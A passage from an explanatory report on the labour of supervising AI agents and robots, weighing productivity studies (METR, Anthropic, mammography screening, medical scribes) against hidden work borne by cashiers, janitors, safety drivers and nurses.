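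Supervision explains part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Without that work, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than tasks done without AI, so it accounts for a little over half of the slowdown. Prompting, waiting and idle time also grew, and together they outweighed the time saved on writing code and looking things up. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to newer projects or unfamiliar code.

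The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 newcomers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR regards these results as very weak evidence about the size of the change and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others declined to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

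Programmers in the trial also often worked on something else while waiting for an agent, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Any account of supervision will share this problem, because if a programmer looks after three agents for an hour, a stopwatch can't divide that hour between three tasks. The sensible measure is the work finished in a day, counting the time spent on faults that day or later.

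Newer estimates of output are much higher. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven of its technical staff in January and had a language model judge how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By those estimates, the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks where they used AI. The research group Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and estimated that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours.

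It is harder to say how much value such speed adds. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR was able to examine the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial in which everyone had been wrong.

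Output per person has risen at the companies that build these systems. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. He describes this as his own opinion, and colleagues at METR disagree with it. The estimate depends heavily on the condition about quality, because the total fully counts code that somebody will have to fix later.

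Software that tracks engineering teams provides evidence about the time lost later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains did. This doesn't necessarily mean the gains have gone, because the growth rates apply to different starting amounts. If a developer spends 20 hours a week writing code and two reviewing it, a 10% saving on writing is two hours, while a 50% increase in review, five times as large, adds only one. The rise in incidents is more worrying, since one bad failure can cost more than a month of reviewing.

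### Managing agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, reports that by August the agents the company's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even outside the technical departments, an employee who read everything their agents wrote would spend half the week reading.

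People responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to keep track of them, work that Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many hours supervision took.

The press gave two versions of another figure. Business Today wrote that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, wrote that waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays. In both versions, the idle time is the agent's. An agent that waits an hour for a two-minute answer takes two minutes of its supervisor's time, plus the time the supervisor needs to remember what the agent was doing. The waiting does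 show that Anthropic's staff had reached their fan-out.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from coordinating people who now produce more, but Anthropic was also growing quickly, and growing companies hold more meetings.

Output per person still rose. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, contracts per legal employee 3.1-fold, sales per salesperson 1.7-fold and invoices per accounts-payable employee 1.4-fold, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The clerk in the invoice example processed 2.2 times as many invoices with the agent. If her output had risen only 1.4-fold, each invoice would have taken her 8.6 minutes, a saving of 3.4 minutes instead of 6.5. Real accounts departments do much besides entering invoices, such as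 chasing approvals, so we should expect a smaller gain even from an excellent agent.

These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents and whose employees know them better than almost anyone. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' output rose sharply. But the engineers chose whether to adopt, and those with a lot of code to write had the most reason to. Few other workplaces have thousands of staff this willing to reorganise their work around agents, though Anthropic may still be a preview of what happens elsewhere.

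### Screening, medical notes and payrolls

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals are used to running trials. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the MASAI trial, an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

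Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. With AI, radiologists did 61,248 readings instead of 109,692, a 44% reduction. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, while the false alarm rate barely changed, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. In a 2026 follow-up, slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, a sign that the system had not simply led radiologists to overlook cancers.

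The trial counted readings rather than the time they took, but each reading with AI would have had to take almost 80% longer to cancel out the saving. A person still looked at every mammogram, so the AI remained fully supervised. Most of the work saved was that of the second radiologist, who had previously checked the first radiologist's reading.

AI note-taking has saved less. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record, which the doctor then reads, corrects and signs. Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to one of two such products or to their usual way of working (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Compared with the usual way, one product cut the time doctors spent in their notes by 9.5%, and the other by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

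This figure accounts for the time the doctors spent on corrections, because they made them inside the notes. If a note takes five minutes, a 9.5% saving is about 28 seconds, or roughly nine minutes over a day with 20 patients. But the doctors used the software in only about 30% of visits. If notes for the other visits took as long as before, the better product cut note time by about a third in the visits where they used it.

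For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and linked the answers to payroll records. People who used AI chatbots said they saved 2.8% of their working time, about an hour in a 37-hour week. The records showed no effect on pay or hours worked, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

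An hour a week is far less than 11. The surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, when agents were rare and people mostly typed questions into a chatbot. The saving may have been real even though working hours didn't change, since an employee who finishes early usually starts another task. Payrolls can therefore stay flat while people honestly report saving time. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who didn't use them. Teachers, for instance, had to work out whether pupils had written their own homework.

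### Whether supervision cancels the benefit

Automation saves no time when supervising it takes as long as doing the task. A driver who supervises a Level 2 car for an hour has still spent an hour on the journey, so any benefit has to come from comfort or safety. The same is true of a robotaxi with a safety driver aboard, but not of one that shares a remote agent with dozens of others.

In office work, supervision seems to use up a large part of the time automation saves, but not all of it. Checking and repair take 4.5 of the clerk's 11 minutes, or 41%. According to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*, Anthropic cut an estimated gain of 1.8% a year in labour productivity to between 1% and 1.2% once it allowed for validation, error handling and rework, a loss of 33% to 44%. For Hinds and colleagues' workers the loss is 58%, if the 11 hours are the saving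 before supervision is subtracted. An invented example, an economic estimate and a survey are a poor basis for an average. But no one has produced good enough evidence that supervision generally uses up the whole gain, apart from the 2025 METR trial, which tested tools that programmers have since replaced.

Comparisons of this kind often understate what automation saves, because people's work needs checking too. The account for one invoice treated the clerk's own entries as perfect. If she gets 2% wrong by hand and each missed mistake takes up four hours, mistakes add 4.8 minutes to every invoice she enters herself. The agent, which had been losing her a quarter of a minute per invoice, now saves her about four and a half minutes. In the Swedish screening programme, people had been checking other people's work for years, and most of the saving came from those checks. But someone who types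 in an invoice also reads it, so part of the check takes no extra time, and a manager learns which mistakes each clerk tends to make. That is harder with an agent, whose mistakes may change with every update.

In the invoice example, supervision shrinks less than optimists expect as systems improve. When the fault rate drops from 10% to 1%, average repair time per invoice falls from 90 seconds to nine, but the check still takes three minutes. Most of the benefit arrives only when the clerk stops checking every entry, which depends on what a missed mistake would cost. People who trust an agent more also give it more to do. If the checking time per task halves and the number of tasks triples, the total time spent checking rises by half. Something like this probably happened at Anthropic, where the share of sessions spent on meta-work doubled while the models got better. If so, the extra supervision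 resulted from the benefit rather than reducing it, but it still took up people's time.

Some supervision saves time later. Suppose the clerk spends 15 minutes on a report that leads the developer to cut the fault rate from 10% to 8%. She then saves an average of 18 seconds of repair per invoice and recovers the 15 minutes after 50 invoices. If only one report in ten leads to such a fix, recovering the time takes 500 invoices on average, which a busy clerk processes in a few months.

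Hinds and colleagues found that people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% among those who reported the least benefit. This makes it less likely that supervision cancels the benefit, although careful workers may simply do better with any tool. But Hinds and colleagues call only a small share of botsitting productive, such as verifying high-stakes work or adding knowledge that the AI could not have had. They regard most of it as drudgery, such as pasting the same background into several tools. Because that drudgery has no lasting benefit, only a little of the 6.4 hours counts as investment.

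Firms may have to invest more than individual workers can. People interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), at 58 companies that use Claude, said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it. Comparing supervision with time saved on a single task leaves this out because, as in the substitution myth, the task is treated as unchanged. Anthropic's customers are not a neutral sample, but their experience suggests that a firm that adds an agent without changing the job will mostly get more supervision work.

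Finally, some of the gains are not in time. A radiology department would have reason to keep the Swedish system even if it had saved no readings, because it found more cancers. Medical note-taking software may be another case. In a randomised trial that Majid Afshar and colleagues ran with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, also published in 2025, those who had the software reported less exhaustion from work. If that keeps a tired doctor from leaving, the hospital gains more than it would from nine minutes a day of saved time. A count that includes such benefits also has to include the matching harms. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and a doctor who saves time by signing drafts unread will miss them.

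## Who does the supervising and who gains from it

The person who spends time checking an agent's work is often not the person whose time it saves, although the calculation for one invoice treated them as the same. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes an American airport whose administrators put four floor-scrubbing robots to work in March 2020. The manufacturer supplied them free in return for being able to test new software in a busy building. The janitors, who worked for a separate cleaning contractor, got extra work, which one of them said added ten minutes to the daily routine.

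Researchers call this work hidden or invisible labour. Systems need it, but it is missing from the job descriptions, budgets and pay of the people who do it.

### Why the work goes uncounted

Much of the work comes in pieces too small to record. A janitor mops up after a robot or a clerk corrects an entry, then goes back to the job they are paid for. A manager who has bought a machine to save labour has little reason to look for the labour it creates, and won't budget for a problem that looks temporary. Samantha Shorey, a communication researcher, writes in Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) that designers describe this work as a transitional stage, but that the faults behind it persist.

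Shorey also argues that designers take a job's low pay and status as a sign that the work is simple, and then build machines that can't do it properly. Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, makes a similar case about schoolteaching, social work and home health care. The workers whose skill the designers underrated then have to make up for the machines' failures. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because programmers are well paid and the hours they spend supervising agents are seldom recorded on timesheets either.

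According to Moody College of Communication's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*, Shorey and a student collected 50 news articles about automation in recycling from the five years before the pandemic. The articles quoted chief executives, technology designers and facility managers, but no workers.

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word "heteromation" for the cheapest version of this arrangement. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they wrote that automation aimed to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, whereas heteromation pushes critical tasks onto its users. In *Automation and Heteromation* (2017), Nardi and Ekbia use the term for any unpaid or barely paid work that people do through computers and that benefits companies. Their examples include scanning your own groceries, reviewing restaurants online, and doing tiny jobs on Amazon's Mechanical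 Turk for about $2 an hour.

This definition is too broad to show that anyone is getting a bad deal, because it covers both a person who reviews restaurants for fun and one who labels pictures to pay the rent. To judge that, it helps to ask whether the person could have refused and what they got in return. Hidden labour isn't always heteromation. Pony.ai's passengers rarely see the remote operator Yu, for example, but she has a salary.

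### The work around the machine

Sarah Fox, Samantha Shorey and colleagues, in *Patchwork* (2023), use that word for the work people do to close the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. They observed and interviewed workers at two American sites where people deal with waste. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025), in *Pseudo-Automation*, list the three forms that Fox and colleagues identified:

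- Compensating patchwork is doing the machine's job when it fails, as when a recycling sorter picks out the valuable plastic that a robot has dropped.
- Observation patchwork is watching for breakdowns. The sorters checked their plant's two robots every ten minutes.
- Collaborative patchwork is fitting the machine to its surroundings, for example by turning a bottle so that a robot can grip it.

At the airport, the robots halted when travellers crowded them, and often spilled water as they stopped. A janitor who found one stuck had to radio a shift manager, because only one or two managers had proper training. One of those trained managers marked five of the 14 tasks on his official maintenance checklist as ones nobody had taught him. Staff sometimes took the scrubbers off a robot so that it could keep moving and disinfect the floor with ultraviolet light, but then it couldn't pick up dirt.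 The floors were nearly empty at night, but the administrators ran the robots by day because they wanted passengers to see them.

The ten minutes is one janitor's estimate, and it needs to be weighed against whatever cleaning the robots did. Some of the strain also arose because the contractor had furloughed most of its 79 janitors early in the pandemic and had not yet brought all of them back.

Self-checkout machines require staff to supervise customers. Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout pseudo-automation because the machine passes the cashier's work to an untrained customer. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states. A cashier who used to serve one customer at a time now watches four or more, and usually approaches them because something has gone wrong. One customer swore at a cashier who asked about two unpaid items in a bag. To avoid accusing anyone of theft,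 cashiers blamed the machine or repeatedly offered the suspect help. Moradi and colleagues suspect that more accurate machines could make such encounters worse, since cashiers could no longer plausibly blame the computer.

The staffed tills became harder work too, because customers with full trolleys went there. Some cashiers therefore preferred to mind the machines, where they did less lifting and nobody timed them, while others found it dull or stressful. Only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers, so the study provides little evidence about people who lost their jobs. One store manager who had asked for a third employee got a machine instead, which the general manager jokingly called the third employee.

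Some supervisors have to stay out of sight. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots on foot in two districts of Seoul. They also interviewed the robots' operators, staff at 15 businesses and more than 30 people who shared the pavement with the robots. Operators in ordinary clothes and face masks walked behind the robots with controllers, and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their food. An operator who follows one robot has a fan-out of one, so the robot saves no labour on that trip. Some robots probably travelled alone on other days, since a building manager said he could recognise a test day by the young man walking behind the robot.

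The robots also made work for the shops. A delivery rider comes in and takes the order, but staff have to carry it out to a robot, load it, and split it between two robots if it doesn't fit. They also watch a separate app, which beeps and then triggers a phone call if they are slow. The owners valued the free publicity and had some choice, and some refused robot orders at lunchtime. Couriers and cleaners who moved their carts out of the way got nothing for it. Pedestrians also had to give way, because the robots honked at people but went quietly round dogs and boxes. Both districts are government-backed showcases, where the companies have more reason than usual to make the machines look independent.

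Even a tool that works well can need this kind of labour. In November 2018 the emergency department at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Nurses from the rapid response team passed its warnings to the doctors. Elish and Watkins studied the hospital's adoption of the tool in *Repairing Innovation*. It upset the usual hierarchy, because nurses were telling doctors which patients to worry about, based on a program that could not show how it reached its estimates. One nurse, Dina Sarro, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors questioned a warning, "I wouldn't have a good answer".

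The nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules and worked out new routines that made the warnings easier to accept. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mended working relationships that the tool had disturbed. The tool was still in use when their report came out, and the article credits the nurses with much of its survival. The nurses would have had to do this work even if the predictions had been more accurate, because the doctors also had to believe them. Nurses at other hospitals have had less influence. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database describes how an imperfect product became policy and left nurses to deal with its problems.

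### Pay, risk and prospects

People whose official job is to supervise do get paid for it. Of the 26 Chinese safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed in 2022, 16 had driven for gig platforms and eight had driven taxis. One said the pay wasn't very good but covered the essentials. He or she added that insurance and a housing fund made the job much better than driving for DiDi, a big Chinese ride-hailing platform. The companies were selective, and in one training group about half the recruits failed the exams.

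The risks fell largely on the drivers. Engineers and other developers did not have to ride in the cars on road tests. The law held the safety driver responsible for traffic offences, even those caused by the software alone. One company gave its drivers some money when this happened but could not restore the points they lost on their licences. A bad record can keep a driver from getting other driving work, so the software's mistakes could damage these drivers' main qualification.

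Drivers' prospects were also poor. Nine of the 26 had already left the occupation. Drivers complained that they learned little from staring at a car all day, and expected companies to replace them with younger people or do without them. One wanted the technology to improve enough to make her job easier, but not so much that she lost it.

Office workers who manage AI agents face less danger, but many have taken on the role without a raise or a new title, according to Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots — Without Getting Manager Pay*. At Daytona, an AI start-up, each of the 16 engineers oversees about five agents. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at the appliance maker Electrolux, manages both people and agents. She says the agents can be more demanding, and that they helped her build her own company. These are individual cases without pay figures.

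The invoice clerk's agent cuts the time for each invoice from 12 minutes to 5.5. If her hourly pay stays the same, the labour cost of an invoice falls by 54%, and the saving goes to her employer, the agent's seller or the firm's customers. She will get a share if people who supervise agents well are scarce, or if she can bargain for one. Paying her a full manager's salary is harder to justify, because she doesn't have to hire anyone, settle disputes or look after anybody's career.

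The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which covered more than 300,000 firms, gives some idea of how such gains are divided. Firms using AI, robots or other advanced technologies had 11.4% higher labour productivity, but a smaller share of what they produced went to workers. The survey predates AI agents, and the firms that adopted these technologies may already have differed from the others.

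### Customers who work for nothing

Customers who use self-checkout benefit mostly from a shorter queue. Suppose a cashier scans a small basket in one minute and a customer takes two. One attendant with six machines can then serve 180 customers an hour, the same number as three cashiers. The shop saves two people's wages, or about $27 an hour at the $13.58 that the median US cashier earned in May 2022. The 180 customers together spend three more hours at the tills. If the shop passed on the whole saving, before paying for the machines, each customer would get 15 cents for the extra minute, or about $9 an hour. But someone who would have queued for five minutes is better off even without a discount. Whether customers are exploited therefore depends a good deal on whether the shop keeps enough staffed tills to give them a choice.

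Shops don't always gain either. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all cut back on self-checkout, often citing theft and other losses.

Drivers who test software for its maker usually do so willingly. The Tesla owners who chose routes to find faults got early access to FSD Beta, and several evidently enjoyed the search. But when a report leads to a fix, the developer owns the corrected software and can sell it to everyone else. The person who reported the fault benefits only as any other user does, and may still pay a monthly fee. In an open-source project, anyone can use the improved program, including whoever reported the fault. The airport made a reasonable trade by accepting free robots in return for testing them, but the janitors, whose reports were part of what the manufacturer received, had no say in it.

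### Training a replacement

A more serious charge is that supervisors are helping to abolish their own jobs. *Pre-Automation* (Vertesi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) is named after a strategy in which a company builds up a large outsourced workforce while investing in machines to replace it. In 2014, Amazon filed 30 patent applications for delivery drones while setting up a two-hour delivery service in Manhattan with couriers on foot. By 2017, more than 40% of Uber's patents concerned self-driving vehicles. Vertesi and colleagues propose that gig workers help such companies by getting customers used to the service, bearing the cost of vehicles that may soon be obsolete, and supplying data about routes and obstacles that engineers can use to automate the work.

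Vertesi and colleagues interviewed 41 contract workers but call these propositions speculative. They inferred the companies' plans from patents, hiring and investments, without seeing internal discussions. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora at the end of 2020, so its drivers did not train an in-house replacement. The drivers did build a market for robotaxis, which Uber now offers in London with Wayve's technology.

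Safety drivers are a clearer case, because they are needed only while the cars have faults, and their job is to find those faults. By August 2026 Tesla appeared to have removed the monitors from its cars in Austin.

This charge is hard to reconcile with the complaint about patchwork. If the faults are permanent, supervisors aren't training their replacements, and if they are training them, the designers are right to call the work temporary. Both may be partly true of robotaxis. Waymo's cars still need people, but about one remote agent for every 43 cars instead of a driver in each, so most of the people who did the driving can't move into the remaining jobs.

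### When supervising is the better job

Some of the work that machines take over is bad for the people who do it. The Next Web's *The recycling industry loses 40 per cent of its workers every year* (2026) reports that waste sorting has an annual staff turnover of 40 per cent and a fatality rate eight times the national average. A family firm in east London is training a humanoid robot, which isn't operational yet, to do the sorting. Supervising such a robot from another room would be much safer than sorting. But the women at the American recycling plant still stood beside the machinery, minding the robots on top of their own jobs, and Shorey says "they're not getting paid any differently". Supervision is safer only if it moves the supervisor away from the danger, as it does for remote operators but not for safety drivers.

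Many supervisors like the work. The women at the recycling plant were proud of it and of the tools they had invented to free stuck rubbish. Programmers started running several agents at once without a manager telling them to. Automation also creates jobs, such as those of remote operators and robotaxi depot staff. Firms in the 2019 Census survey reported that new technology increased their demand for skilled workers but had limited or unclear effects on how many people they employed. Some people may therefore get better jobs, though not necessarily the people who lost the old ones.

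### What would settle it in one workplace

The same robot can reduce the staff's work in one building and add to it in another, so the dispute is easier to settle one workplace at a time. If 20 janitors on a shift each lose ten minutes to the robots, the robots save labour only when a person would need more than 200 minutes to clean the same floors. The airport could check this in a week by having the janitors note each interruption and then measuring the floor the robots clean.

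To show that the staff are better off, their employer would need to compare pay, injuries and workload before and after the change, and include the people who have left. Most studies of cashiers can interview only those who stayed, which will make the change look better for staff than it was. A shop could also let its cashiers choose between working the staffed tills and supervising the machines at the same hourly pay. If nearly all of them chose supervising, it would be hard to argue that it was the worse job.

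Recording the number of interventions per machine over a year or two would help show whether the work is temporary. If the number hardly falls, the employer should treat supervision as a permanent job and budget for it. If it falls quickly, the staff need to know while they still have time to train for something else.

### What people have proposed

The janitors suggested having one person look after the robots. On the invented figures, the interruptions add up to less than half of an eight-hour shift, so that person could also do other work. Some janitors wanted an app for sending a robot to a spill, and one asked for the training that only his managers had received. Any of these would probably cost less than leaving everyone to guess where the robots are.

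Recognition costs even less, but it does little good if it is only praise. Executives visited the recycling plant every month to admire the machines and took much less notice of the sorters' work. Writing the supervision into the sorters' job descriptions would give them something to cite when they asked for more money.

Several proposals would give workers more say. According to MIT Sloan, Elish wants organisations to give the people who do repair work the resources they need and involve them throughout a project. Shorey calls for union representation and basic protections for contractors, and suggests that governments use their contracts with technology companies to demand better standards. Data & Society (2026) wants research on workers' experience of AI to support organising and bargaining, and complains that policy debates offer retraining instead. Cheon and Shin want the robot trials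 to assess their effect on participating shops, and would require operators to publish how often people intervene. The publication requirement would need legal force, since all seven companies that Senator Markey asked for such figures refused to disclose them.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. The best comes from Sepsis Watch, where the nurses had a recognised part in running the tool and it stayed in use, but that was a single hospital with an unusually committed team.

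Developers can answer reports without a new law and for very little money. One Chinese safety driver described the satisfaction of seeing a fault disappear a few days after he had reported it, while another, whose reports led to nothing, concluded that the company didn't want to give him much attention. The shift manager at the airport wanted the robots' manufacturer only to tell him when it had updated the software, whether it had dealt with the faults his staff had reported, and whether the robots would now take a different route.
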